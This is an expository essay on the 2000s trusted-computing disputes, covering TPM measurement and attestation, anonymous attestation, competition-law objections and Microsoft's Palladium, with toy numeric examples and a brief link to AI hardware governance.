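# The trusted computing disputes of the 2000s and their lessons for AI hardware governance

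## How a computer can prove to others what software it runs

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer record which software it runs, prove that record to others, and tie secrets to the record. In 1999 a group of computer companies began work on a security chip for this purpose, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which they hoped to see in every PC. The group took the name Trusted Computing Group in 2003, and its members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD. Its plans set off a dispute that lasted until about 2006 and later resumed over phones, web browsers and PCs. Some current proposals to govern artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it rely on the same techniques.

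All of these cases raise the question of whom a computer's security serves when its owner and an outside party want different things. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (2003), in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, asked, "security for whom?" Suppose a customer logs in to her bank from a PC infected with a virus. Both she and the bank want to know about the virus. If she then buys a film online, the studio wants her PC to run a player that blocks copying, but she may prefer one that doesn't. The bank and the studio are both *relying parties*, meaning that each receives a report on the software in her machine and uses it to make a decision. The hardware that produces the report works the same way in both cases. Schoen, in *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded that such reports benefit the owner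 only when the relying party shares her interests.

Before trusted computing, a relying party had little evidence of what software a computer was running beyond what the software reported about itself. A web server could request a browser's name, but any browser could send the name of another. Schoen recalls that some online banks claimed to "require" Microsoft's browser, and that customers with other browsers set them to impersonate it. A program altered by a virus can likewise give every answer that the original would have given. For outsiders to be able to believe a report, it has to come from a part of the machine that ordinary software cannot rewrite, and that part has to record each program before the program can interfere.

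### Measuring software as it starts

The technique begins with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-1, the function in the TPM specifications of the 2000s, produces a 160-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives an unrelated number. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. A program's hash can therefore be used to identify it. In trusted computing, a *measurement* is a hash of a piece of software that the machine records before the software runs.

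Measurement starts when the machine powers on. The first code to run is firmware stored in memory that is hard or impossible to alter. It hashes the bootloader (the small program that finds and starts the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure drivers and applications. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) sets out the general rule that each piece of code measures the next before handing control to it.

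The firmware records the bootloader before giving it control, so a tampered bootloader cannot leave itself out of the record, as it could if it had to record itself. It can still send false measurements of whatever it loads next, which makes every later measurement suspect, but its own measurement remains reliable.

Nothing measures the first piece of code. The Trusted Computing Group calls such a component a root of trust, which it defines as a component that people have to trust because its misbehaviour might go undetected. Anyone who relies on the chain has to trust the manufacturer's claims about the firmware and the chip.

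The TPM keeps the measurements in special registers, at least 16 of them in the 2007 overview. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one. It can only send a measurement, which the chip combines with the old contents by the rule

new register = H(old register || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means that one string of bits follows the other. Engineers call this operation "extending" the register. Because the hash runs only one way, nobody can take a measurement out again, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of a handbook on a later version of the TPM, explain. The register goes back to its starting value when the machine restarts, and the chain begins afresh.

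A toy version with small numbers shows the structure. It is not secure, and it shows nothing except the structure. Replace the hash with the rule

new = (10 × old + measurement) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97, and start the register at 0. Suppose that the three pieces of software have measurements 12, 35 and 7. The first step gives 12. The second gives 10 × 12 + 35 = 155, which leaves 58. The third gives 10 × 58 + 7 = 587, which leaves 5. The table compares this start-up with one in which someone has altered the second piece, so that it measures 36, and with one in which the first two pieces load in the opposite order.

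| Register | 12, 35, 7 | 12, 36, 7 | 35, 12, 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At power-on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first piece | 12 | 12 | 35 |
| After the second piece | 58 | 59 | 71 |
| After the third piece | 5 | 15 | 38 |

So the final number depends on every measurement and on their order, and one register can represent a sequence of any length. The toy version isn't secure because anyone can work it backwards. An attacker who had loaded the altered piece could follow it with a piece that measures 94 instead of 7. Since 10 × 59 + 94 = 684, which leaves a remainder of 5, the register would show the same value as if the software had not been altered. With a real hash, the attacker would have to find software whose 160-bit hash fits exactly, and no one has the computing power for that search.

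The number 5 stands for the whole sequence but does not reveal its parts, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log can grow long, so the machine stores it outside the chip on ordinary storage, where software can tamper with it. Tampering does little harm, because anyone who has both the log and a trustworthy copy of the register can replay the log through the rule and check that they match. If the machine loaded the altered piece and someone then edits the log to read 12, 35, 7, the replay gives 5 while the register holds 15. An attacker can delete the log, which makes the register hard to interpret, but cannot write a false log that matches the register.

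### From a record to a proof

Software on a PC could send a bank false register values, so the TPM chip has to sign the real ones. A digital signature uses two linked keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. The TPM keeps its private signing key inside the chip, so a valid signature shows that the register values came from there. A certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM. This guarantee relies on the unique endorsement key in each chip, which raises problems of anonymity.

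*Remote attestation* is the signed report that results. With the bank as relying party and the toy numbers as contents, the exchange in the Trusted Computing Group's overview runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank's server picks a fresh random number, say 6041, and sends it to the customer's PC with a request for the register values.
2. Software on the PC gathers the log and passes the request to the TPM.
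3. The TPM signs the random number together with the register value: 6041 and 5.
4. The PC sends back the signed values, the log, and the certificates for the signing key.
5. The server checks the certificates and the signature, and checks that the random number is the one it sent.
6. The server replays the log to confirm that it gives 5, compares the measurements with a list of values that the bank accepts, and decides whether to go ahead.

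The random number prevents replay. Without it, malware could save a report that the chip signed last week, when the PC was clean, and present it today. Because the bank chose 6041 a moment ago, the signature must be newer than that. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document that gives the field a common vocabulary, points out that this dates only the signature, and the measurements may be much older. At noon, the TPM signs values that the machine recorded at start-up in the morning. If an attacker has since broken into a running program through a bug, the recorded hash of that program is unchanged.

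Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish two jobs that the bank's server does in the example. A *verifier* examines the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. One server can do both jobs, or different companies can do them. The machine can get a signed verdict from the verifier and show it to many relying parties, as a traveler shows one passport at several borders. Alternatively, the relying party can forward the machine's evidence to a verifier, as an employer orders a background check. Either way, a company that runs the verifier for many services holds the list of accepted software for all of them.

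### Identity without a verdict

Step six is the only point in the exchange where anyone judges the software. As Schoen explains, the hash in an attestation distinguishes one program from another, or an altered copy from the original, but does not indicate whether either is good or bad.

Suppose a virus has altered one copy of a browser, and the owner of a second copy has altered it herself to block advertisements. Neither copy's hash is on the bank's list, and the bank can't tell from the hashes which change was hostile. A third copy is exactly as its maker shipped it, so its hash matches the list, but it has a serious security hole. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whoever writes the list decides what counts as good.

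According to the 2007 overview, manufacturers would supply most of the reference values by hashing each component after testing it and publishing the hash in a signed document. In principle, anyone willing to take measurements could issue such documents, and relying parties would choose which issuers to trust. The values were hard to keep current because every bug fix changes the component's hash. The overview acknowledged that updates would invalidate the published values but left the remedy largely to vendors. A relying party that accepts many combinations of software has to track every version of every part. It is far easier to accept a few mainstream products and reject the rest, but a relying party that does this rejects harmless programs nobody has vetted along with known viruses.

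### Sealed storage, memory curtaining and secure input and output

Microsoft (2003) described four features of its trusted computing project for Windows, the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). One is attestation, and the other three protect data inside the machine.

*Sealed storage* is encryption that can be undone only on the same machine running the same software. Schoen explains that PCs normally keep their encryption keys on the same disk as the files those keys protect, so an intruder can copy both. He compares this to leaving a safe's combination in the same room as the safe. With sealing, the PC encrypts the file under an ordinary key, and the TPM then encrypts that key together with chosen register values, using another key that stays in the chip. To open the file, software requests the ordinary key from the TPM, which releases it only if its registers hold the values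 specified by whoever sealed the file.

Schoen gives the example of a private diary. In terms of the toy example, the owner seals her diary while the register holds 5. If SirCam, a worm of the time that mailed files from infected PCs to strangers, sent out the diary, the recipient could not read it because his machine lacks the key. If an intruder alters her software so that the register comes out at 15, she cannot open the diary on her own machine either. The same happens if she changes the software herself, so before a planned update she needs a way to reseal the file to the new values. In this example, the owner chose which software could open the file. When a publisher's program does the sealing, the publisher makes that choice, and the owner cannot open the file with any other software.

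*Memory curtaining*, which Microsoft called strong process isolation, stops programs from reading or changing one another's memory. Ordinary PCs already separate programs, but the operating system can see into all of them, and so can malware that takes it over. Curtaining shuts out even the operating system. It complements sealing, which protects data on the disk but not after a program has opened it. Curtaining also makes attestation more valuable, because a measurement taken when a program starts is of little use if another program can then change that program in memory.

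*Secure input and output* protects the route from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen. It mainly guards against keyloggers, which record what a person types, and screen-grabbers, which record what the screen displays. It also lets a program distinguish a person at the keyboard from another program imitating one. Here again the protection applies to everyone, so the computer's owner cannot record a protected screen any more than malware can.

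A TPM alone cannot provide all this. It supplies the keys and registers for sealing and attestation, whereas curtaining and the secure path to the user required changes to the processor, the chipset, and the USB and graphics hardware. Microsoft planned all of these for NGSCB. This caused confusion from the start, because some people arguing about "trusted computing" meant a cheap chip on the motherboard and others meant a redesigned PC.

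### Who records and who enforces

They also disagreed about what the chip itself could do. An early version of Anderson's text had the chip take charge when the PC started, check each component and execute it. Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, replied from IBM's research division, where he had tried the chip under both Windows and Linux, that it "doesn't execute anything". It accepts requests and returns replies. By August 2003 Anderson too was describing a passive monitor, though he presented this as a change in the design. The Trusted Computing Group's own principle was that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but may not misreport which states it has been in. A separate process then decides how to respond. (Firmware that refuses to start unapproved software is a different technique, secure boot, and works without any report to outsiders.)

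Enforcement therefore happens mostly outside the TPM. A bank's server ends the session, or a film server does not send the film. Software on the PC can enforce rules too. Microsoft explained that an application might require a signed licence before running, and that the application itself would impose the condition, not the security kernel beneath it. The TPM withholds only sealed keys, and only when its registers do not match the values set by whoever sealed the data.

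Safford thought this division answered the critics. He argued that a tool that can secure any application will also secure bad ones, and that the blame belongs to the application. Anderson answers the related point that an owner can always switch the chip off by saying that she would then lose the keys that decrypt her files and run her bank account. Schoen makes the same point about attestation, where the owner may decline to send a report but cannot send a false one. The three writers' descriptions of the hardware are compatible. They disagree about how free the owner is to refuse when she can hardly avoid dealing with the relying party, and the design of the chip cannot settle that.

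The owner's physical control of the machine remains a problem. Safford wrote that the chip was meant to protect the user's data from outside attack, and that resisting the owner is a much harder problem. Microsoft did not design NGSCB to withstand hardware attacks by whoever controls the machine either. Private keys stay inside the TPM, so eavesdropping on the wires between it and the processor will not expose them. But eavesdropping could expose a key that the TPM has unsealed, because that key must travel to the processor before software can use it. This matters little if the report is meant to protect the owner from viruses, since she gains nothing by attacking her own chip. It matters more to a relying party that distrusts the owner, because anyone who extracts the signing key can forge every report that follows. Birkholz and colleagues note that many uses of attestation require keys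 that the owner cannot extract, and they list protections ranging from simple software isolation to specialised hardware that resists attackers who open the chip's casing.

AI hardware governance is the use of AI chips and the systems around them to monitor, verify or limit what people do with AI. It focuses on chips because, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, outsiders can detect, restrict and count computing power more easily than data or algorithms. It draws on measurement and attestation because a regulator or a rival state, like the film studio, wants to know what runs on a machine whose owner it may not trust. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a security module for data-centre AI chips that would offer remote attestation. Unlike the TPM, the module would also enforce rules, by blocking a chip without valid firmware or, where one applies, an up-to-date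 operating licence.

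## The TPM, machine identity and control of the standard

Intel had tried to give every PC an identity before the TPM existed. In January 1999 it announced that each processor in its forthcoming Pentium III line would carry a unique 96-bit serial number. Intel would write the number into the chip at the factory, and any program on the PC could read it. The company said this would make online purchases safer and help businesses keep track of their computers. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* lists the serial number among the features Intel intended to use to establish each machine's identity in 1999 and prepare for further security features in 2000.

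On 25 January three privacy groups, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Privacy International, announced a boycott. They feared that websites could use the number to track people across the internet without their knowledge. Intel had promised a program to switch the number off, but the number came back on whenever the PC restarted. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Intel agreed the same day to reverse the default, so that users would have to switch the number on. The boycott continued, and EPIC's David Banisar objected that a website could still refuse entry to anyone who kept the number hidden. In February Intel explained that the "off" setting came from a utility that many makers of consumer PCs were installing, and said it saw no issue for corporate users. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that Junkbusters accused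 Intel of deceiving the public. The World Socialist Web Site's *Privacy rights threatened by Intel's new computer chip* (1999) reported that privacy advocates also complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (1999) raised a different objection in *Intel's Processor ID*, arguing that the number would not help online commerce or prevent fraud. He wrote that an identity card works if the merchant can examine it and check that it isn't forged. A website cannot examine a processor, and software on the PC could send a false serial number as easily as a false browser name. The scheme therefore exposed honest users to tracking without giving relying parties proof of a machine's identity.

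Intel eventually agreed to work with PC makers to switch the number off during manufacture, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000). In April 2000 an Intel source told the journalist Declan McCullagh that the company had left the number out of its next processor, Willamette. McCullagh wrote that Intel hoped to avoid another campaign by privacy activists (*Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). Intel also dropped hardware support for digital certificates, a feature banks would have liked. A week later Intel confirmed that the number was gone but denied that privacy was the reason. The Register (2000) didn't believe the denial, though it also blamed software firms' apathy.

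### From a serial number to an endorsement key

In October 1999 Intel formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance with Compaq, HP, IBM and Microsoft, and more than 70 companies joined within a month. The alliance published version 1.0 of its specification in January 2001. In 2002 IBM released the ThinkPad T30, the first computer to include hardware based on the specification.

Anderson thought the reaction to the serial number had made Intel pause and "seek safety in numbers". Intel's outline partly supports him, because it presents the serial number as a first step, but the motive is his inference. There was also a practical reason for an alliance, as Safford recalls that several companies were looking at similar chips and needed a common standard. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003.

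A TPM's identity is harder to fake than the Pentium III's serial number. Each chip has a unique *endorsement key*. The manufacturer can record the public half, and the TPM can prove that it holds the private half, which software without access to the chip cannot do. This removes the weakness Schneier described but makes the privacy problem worse. If the TPM used the endorsement key in every attestation, a bank, a shop and a film studio would all receive the same unforgeable identifier, and they could compare records to link everything the machine had done with any of them.

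Safford conceded that the key "uniquely identifies the platform" and advised owners who cared about privacy to turn it off. An owner who turns the key off can still protect her files with the TPM but cannot prove to anyone else that the chip is genuine.

Putting the same key into every TPM would make the chips indistinguishable. *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms*, a 2004 paper by Camenisch from IBM's Zurich laboratory, explains that this would fail once someone extracted the key from a single chip and published it, because relying parties could no longer tell real TPMs from fakes. The designers needed a scheme that kept uncompromised chips indistinguishable from one another but still allowed stolen keys to be detected.

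### The privacy certificate authority

Their first remedy was a third party, the *privacy certificate authority*, which knows the endorsement keys of all genuine TPMs. For the bank customer, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Her TPM creates a new key pair, called an attestation identity key.
2. It sends the public half to the authority and uses its endorsement key to show which chip is asking.
3. The authority finds the endorsement key on its list and issues a certificate for the new key.
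4. The TPM signs its attestation with the new key, and the PC sends the bank the certificate as well.

The bank never sees the endorsement key. When the customer rents a film, her TPM can create another key and obtain a certificate for it, so the bank and the studio have no common identifier to compare. If someone extracts an endorsement key and publishes it, the authority removes that key from its list. If a thief secretly sells copies instead, the authority may notice implausibly many requests under one endorsement key and refuse them.

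However, the authority knows which machine is behind each certificate. If it colludes with the bank, or if the bank gets its records some other way, the bank can identify the TPM. The bank also has to trust the authority not to certify fake TPMs. The authority is hard to run in practice because it has to be available online for every new certificate, yet be as secure as a certificate authority that normally works offline.

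Safford replied that owners could choose their own certificate authority and use a different one for each identity. But a bank decides whose certificates it will accept, and Camenisch thought it unclear who would run such an authority.

### Direct anonymous attestation

Ernie Brickell of Intel, Jan Camenisch of IBM and Liqun Chen of HP designed a second remedy, *direct anonymous attestation*, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The Group included it in version 1.2 of its TPM specification in 2003.

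Direct anonymous attestation needs an issuer, but not for every transaction. The TPM picks a secret number and sends it to the issuer in masked form. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs the masked number without learning the secret. The TPM can then prove to any relying party that it holds a signed secret, without revealing the secret. The design aims to stop the issuer from recognising the chip later, even if the issuer and the relying party pool their records.

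The TPM does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing more. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) starts from a simple version, which small numbers can illustrate. In this example, every result is the remainder after division by 23, and the chip's secret is 7. The chip computes 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, and shows the bank 13. It must now prove that it knows the exponent that produced 13.

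1. The TPM picks a random number, 5, and sends 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The bank replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The TPM calculates 5 − 4 × 7 = −23. Powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps here, so it can add 33 and send 10.
4. The bank checks that 2^10 × 13^4 leaves 9, the number from the first step. It does.

A cheat who didn't know the exponent could prepare a matching first message only by guessing the challenge. The answer 10 doesn't reveal the 7, because the random 5 masks it. The bank could find a secret this small by trial and error, but the real scheme uses numbers far too large for that. The full proof also covers the issuer's signature.

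A proof that reveals nothing would make stolen secrets hard to detect, so each attestation also carries a pseudonym. The TPM calculates it from the secret f and a base b:

pseudonym = b^f mod p

where p is a large prime. The TPM proves that the f in the pseudonym is the one that the issuer signed. The table keeps p = 23 and compares two chips.

| Source of the base | Base | Pseudonym of the chip with secret 7 | Pseudonym of the chip with secret 5 |
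| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's name | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| The film studio's name | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A random choice by the chip | 18 | 6 | 3 |

If the base is derived from the bank's name, the first chip shows 13 on every visit, so the bank can recognise the machine when it returns but cannot match it to the 8 in the studio's records. If the chip uses a new random base each time, the bank cannot tell whether two visits came from the same machine. A base that changes daily lets the bank link only visits made on the same day.

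Suppose that someone breaks into the first chip and publishes its secret, 7. The bank blacklists 7, calculates 2^7, and rejects the pseudonym 13. The studio does the same with its own base and rejects 8. This check also works with random bases, since the relying party knows the base for each attestation.

A thief who builds the secret into a thousand counterfeits without publishing it is harder to catch. The bank may notice that the pseudonym 13 appears implausibly often, but only if it keeps the same base, which also makes every honest customer's visits linkable.

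For this reason, Camenisch judged in 2004 that direct anonymous attestation gave less privacy than a privacy certificate authority, which can issue a fresh certificate for every transaction. He proposed separating the counting from the service. The TPM would first show a linkable pseudonym to whoever does the counting. If that pseudonym had not appeared too often, the TPM would receive an anonymous certificate for one use with one relying party. It would then obtain the service with that certificate, and nobody could connect the two steps. The proposal required no change to the TPM hardware.

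Chen's talk *Direct Anonymous Attestation* described the linking as the user's choice, while according to Camenisch the relying party decides whether to allow a random base. Both descriptions fit the protocol, but the bank may refuse a customer who insists on a random base. Banisar had raised the same problem about the serial number in 1999.

Anonymity can also fail outside the protocol. Software on the PC carries all the TPM's messages, so corrupted software can attach an identifier to each one, as Camenisch notes in the 2007 text. An owner with an unusual combination of programs may be recognisable from the log of measurements, and a customer who logs in to her bank identifies herself by doing so. The cryptography of the original scheme also had a privacy flaw that a passive eavesdropper could exploit, which Smyth, Ryan and Chen found and fixed in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous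 Attestation schemes*.

### Fees, patents and competition law

Better cryptography did not change who controlled the specification. In July 2003 the German economics ministry held a two-day symposium in Berlin on this and other complaints about the Trusted Computing Group. Boedicker (2003) reported on it for the journal of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with the social effects of their field. She wrote that even non-voting members paid $7,500. The Group promised reasonable and non-discriminatory patent licences, but only to members. Outsiders had no influence on the specifications and would learn of them later.

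Christian Koenig, a law professor in Bonn, presented the competition-law case. His slides for the symposium, *TCG und NGSCB auf dem Prüfstand des Wettbewerbsrechts* (2003), dealt with the Group's standard and Microsoft's operating system separately.

The standard came under Article 81 of the EC Treaty, which prohibited agreements between companies that had the object or effect of restricting competition. The companies did not need to intend the effect. Standards can help competition by making products compatible, as Koenig accepted, but they can also keep newcomers out and lock customers in. He set three requirements for an agreement on a standard: it must not bind the participants, legally or in practice; it must be open and transparent; and the process of writing the standard must be open, transparent and non-discriminatory.

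He thought the main difficulty was the terms of membership, which disadvantaged small and medium-sized companies. Members gained influence over the standard, technical knowledge, early access to specifications and licences to essential patents. He raised the effect on open-source projects only as a question. The treaty allowed exemptions for agreements that promoted technical progress and gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they imposed no unnecessary restrictions and did not eliminate competition. His slides therefore gave grounds for an investigation but did not establish a breach.

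The relevant rule for Microsoft was Article 82, on the abuse of a dominant position. The company sold both Windows and applications that competed with other firms' Windows programs. Adding security functions to the operating system would give it new ways to disadvantage those rivals. These functions could also tie the operating system market to the markets for hardware, phones, music and films.

At the symposium Koenig added that lawyers, unlike engineers, could not understand the specification, and that the process behind it was not transparent at all. He advised the companies to keep the European Commission informed.

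The Group made some concessions. At the symposium, its representatives announced two free liaison memberships. *Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie* (Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues, 2008), a study for the same ministry, describes a liaison programme that let government bodies and universities take part in working groups. Companies with fewer than 100 employees could join the lowest tier for $1,000 a year. Joining the top tier still required an invitation from the board, and its members held the seats on the board and the technical committee. In November 2007 the top tier had nine members, seven of them American companies.

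Small firms could therefore afford to join, but they gained little control. Competition law did not change this. In 2008, Büllingen and colleagues still described an investigation as only a possibility. They doubted that it would help much, because authorities had acted in very few information technology cases, and only after years of inquiry. They thought it more practical to negotiate a commitment from the companies, if the companies were willing.

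### German and Chinese responses

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (2003) records the German federal government's April 2003 answer to a formal question from the Christian Democratic opposition about the chip and Microsoft's plans for it. At the symposium that July, data protection officials and other critics called for open code that outsiders could inspect, the ability to use the technology offline, and no updates without the user's consent. They also wanted every user to be free to choose whom to trust as the certifying authority. Koenig asked what influence the officials' demands had on the Group's specifications, and wanted the results put on record.

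The German economics ministry and the EU also paid for research into an open platform that would use the chip without depending on one company's operating system. Researchers in Dresden worked on a kernel of about 20,000 lines of code, small enough for a formal review. It would run beneath an ordinary operating system such as Linux, isolate security-critical programs, and be the only software with direct control of the hardware. The researchers valued the national expertise in high-security software that the work would build. By 2008 they had demonstrators, but Büllingen and colleagues did not consider the technology ready for industrial products.

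China objected to the chip's foreign origin. Officials and companies there feared that trusted computing could shut Chinese firms out of world markets. According to Büllingen and colleagues, official bodies announced in April 2006 that HP and Dell were selling PCs in China with foreign-made TPMs, probably in breach of the country's encryption rules. The companies argued that the chip only identified users. The state cipher authority ruled that it was a commercial encryption product, and a new order banned Chinese users from using foreign encryption products. HP and Dell stopped selling the machines, while Asus and Sony offered PCs with TPMs from the Chinese firm Sinosun. To protect their own market position, Intel and Microsoft helped Sinosun and Lenovo with compatibility tests.

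Chinese manufacturers disagreed about how far to depart from the Group's standard. Lenovo wanted compatibility with foreign products. Jetway, a company with roots in Wuhan's university and research institutes, built chips that did not follow the standard and planned to redevelop the firmware, operating system and applications as well. Büllingen and colleagues knew of no company that used Jetway's chips. The state pursued both approaches, developing incompatible standards for national purposes while Chinese firms took part in the Group. Büllingen and colleagues found almost no public discussion in China of privacy or users' rights. The government wanted the root of trust under national control, which would not by itself give PC owners more control over their machines.

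### Many chips, few attestations

The Group got its chip into PCs. By 2008 TPMs were standard in new business machines such as laptops, and the number installed was probably passing 200 million. Microsoft later required the chip for Windows 11.

Attestation to outsiders did not spread with the TPM. In 2002 Safford wrote that IBM had never recorded any endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to, and that IBM's chips did not yet support certification to third parties. Six years later Büllingen and colleagues found no end-user software for the Trusted Computing Group's technology and few visible industrial applications. A bank that wanted attestations needed customers with suitable chips, an authority or issuer to vouch for the chips, and an up-to-date list of acceptable software, and each of these was of little use without the others.

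Hardly anyone relied on the safeguards, so the absence of a tracking scandal is weak evidence that they worked. In theory, direct anonymous attestation solved the problem that had made the serial number fail, because a chip could prove that it was genuine without giving every website the same identifier. It could not stop a website from demanding a linkable pseudonym or accepting only a few approved programs. The Group's specification left those decisions to the relying party.

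## Microsoft's Palladium and why most of it never shipped

A PC with a TPM still ran ordinary Windows, and malware that took over Windows could read any data that other programs had open. Microsoft wanted to prevent this with Palladium, which it renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003. It planned a small protected system that would run beside Windows, supported by new processors, chipsets, keyboards and graphics cards. The first version was due in Windows Vista, then code-named Longhorn. Vista shipped with disk encryption and little else from the plan.

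### From DVDs to a new kind of PC

Palladium grew out of Hollywood's fear that PC owners would copy its DVDs. In 1997, when studios were raising this concern, Peter Biddle was Microsoft's contact with the makers of DVD drives. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002), the Newsweek article that revealed the project, describes how he joined the researchers Paul England and John Manferdelli and worked with them on the problem in time taken from their regular jobs.

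Biddle doubted that software alone could stop copying, because a PC's owner can inspect any program with a debugger. *Palladium summary?* (Schoen, 2002), Seth Schoen's published notes from a Microsoft briefing that year, reports that Biddle saw protecting privacy and copyright as the same technical problem. In both cases, one party wants to limit what happens to its data on another party's machine, whether it is a hospital sending a patient's file to an insurer or a film studio selling a movie.

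By 1999 the team thought the idea was more useful for privacy and security than for films, but its origin was still visible. That year three Microsoft engineers filed for patents on a "digital rights management operating system". *An Overview of Palladium*, a set of Microsoft slides by LaMacchia, lists all three among Palladium's key contributors.

Intel first turned the idea down, then changed its mind, while AMD joined readily. Microsoft made Palladium an official project in October 2001. In April 2002 it held the first design review with about 37 companies, all under non-disclosure agreements. The public learned of the project from Newsweek in June.

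Levy's list of possible uses included sealed files, films with limits on copying, Word documents that people could read for only a week, and stopping viruses and junk mail. Microsoft later corrected the last claim, saying that Palladium would not itself block viruses or junk mail but would give developers a protected place to build programs that might. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, told Levy that the company had to ship 100 million units "before it really makes a difference".

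When Microsoft dropped the name Palladium, the product manager Mario Juarez said that another company held the rights to it and denied that Microsoft was dodging criticism. Palladium's design needed a better security chip than the first TPM specification described, so the Trusted Computing Group wrote version 1.2 to meet its requirements.

Microsoft first demonstrated NGSCB in May 2003 at WinHEC, its conference for hardware makers. The system shielded a program's memory from an attacker, blocked an altered application, and stopped a remote-control tool from capturing a chat. Microsoft emulated much of the hardware in software because few of the components existed. In October it gave developers a preview and said that the first version would mainly serve businesses.

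### A second system beside Windows

Game consoles keep malware away from sensitive data by running only approved software, but a PC that did the same would lose most of its usefulness. Microsoft therefore let Windows keep running any software and put a second, much smaller system next to it. *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (Cram, 2003), Microsoft's guide for developers, calls the two halves Standard mode and Nexus mode.

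Windows and all existing programs run in Standard mode. Nexus mode contains the *nexus*, a small security kernel, and the *nexus computing agents*, which are programs or parts of programs that need protection. Memory curtaining stops Windows and other agents from accessing an agent's memory. The hardware also blocks access by devices, such as disk controllers, that normally read memory without going through the processor.

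The nexus stayed small by leaving ordinary work to Windows. Windows scheduled the programs, and the nexus encrypted its data before exposing it to Windows. An attacker who controlled Windows could therefore stop an agent from running or delete its files, but could not read them.

This arrangement left less to measure. The Trusted Computing Group's chain of measurements covers the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system. As Schoen understood the 2002 design, the security chip in a Palladium PC would record only the hash of the nexus, which would then identify each agent. Nothing else needed measuring, because the hardware kept everything else out of protected memory. A bank would have had to recognise only one nexus and one agent, whatever drivers were on the customer's PC. Its list of acceptable software would have been far shorter than the lists that made attestation hard to maintain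 elsewhere.

Sealed storage worked much as it does in the TPM, with two additions. The chip mixed a random number into whatever it sealed, so that a program could not seal an empty file and use the result as a hidden serial number. Microsoft's nexus also let the program that sealed a file control whether the file could move to another PC. The program could forbid the move, allow it after the user typed a password, or require the consent of a third party, such as a film publisher. The PC's owner had no say in which of these rules applied.

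### What a text editor's author had to rewrite

Cram suggests writing most of a text editor in Standard mode and adding a small agent that signs documents. Suppose that a company sells such an editor to people who sign contracts. In an ordinary version, the signing key lies on the disk, where malware can copy it. Malware can also show the user one contract while the editor signs another. With an agent, signing could work like this:

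1. The user clicks "Sign". At the editor's request, the nexus starts the agent in its own memory and computes its hash.
2. The editor sends the contract to the agent as a message.
3. The agent displays the contract in a protected window, and the user confirms on a keyboard that Windows cannot listen to.
4. The agent requests its sealed signing key. The nexus releases the key only if the agent's hash matches the one recorded with it.
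5. The agent signs the contract and sends the signature back. The key stays in protected memory.

Malware could still change the contract before the second step, but the user would then see the changed text in the protected window.

To get this, the developer had to separate the signing code from the rest of the editor and rewrite it for an environment that Cram describes as very restricted. The table compares the two.

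| Task | In an ordinary Windows program | In an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange data with the rest of the editor | Share memory, or pass the address where the data lies | Copy the data itself into a message |
| Show a window | Call the functions that Windows provides | Describe the window in XML and let a separate trusted agent draw it |
| Keep the signing key | Save it on the disk | Seal it to the agent's hash |
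| Look for bugs | Use Visual Studio, Microsoft's usual tool | Use a special preview version of other debugging tools |

Messages between the two modes could be slow, so Cram advised sending as little data as possible, in large pieces. An agent's author also had to plan for updates, because a new version could not open the old version's key unless the author had provided a way to transfer it.

Cram compares Nexus mode to a fireproof safe in a house, which is a good place for important documents but not for the living room. Only a small part of the editor had to run in Nexus mode, but nearly all of a secure chat program did, because almost everything in it is sensitive.

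An editing program that hadn't been adapted this way would run on an NGSCB machine as before, with no new protection. Microsoft had promised that old programs would keep working, and it kept that promise by running them outside the protected environment. A company that wanted protected messaging needed both a new PC and a new messaging program.

### Microsoft's assurances

Microsoft said that NGSCB would be off until the user turned it on. In its technical FAQ of July 2003, Microsoft promised that nobody would impose a policy without the user's approval. It opposed building "policing functions" into PCs, and wrote that the design had no means of filtering content or searching the internet for illegal copies. In an interview published by Microsoft (2002), Manferdelli said that the company would release the source code of the nexus so that outsiders could check it.

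Schoen's notes support much of this. He understood from the briefing that Linux would still start on a Palladium PC, and that owners could run any program they liked and even write their own nexus. *Microsoft Palladium*, an article in the Independent (Goldberg, 2002), warned that the plan might "clamp a virtual lock on every new PC", but the design had no such lock. Microsoft had invited the misunderstanding. Manferdelli said in the same interview that memory in Palladium PCs would run only "trusted" code, without explaining that he meant the protected part.

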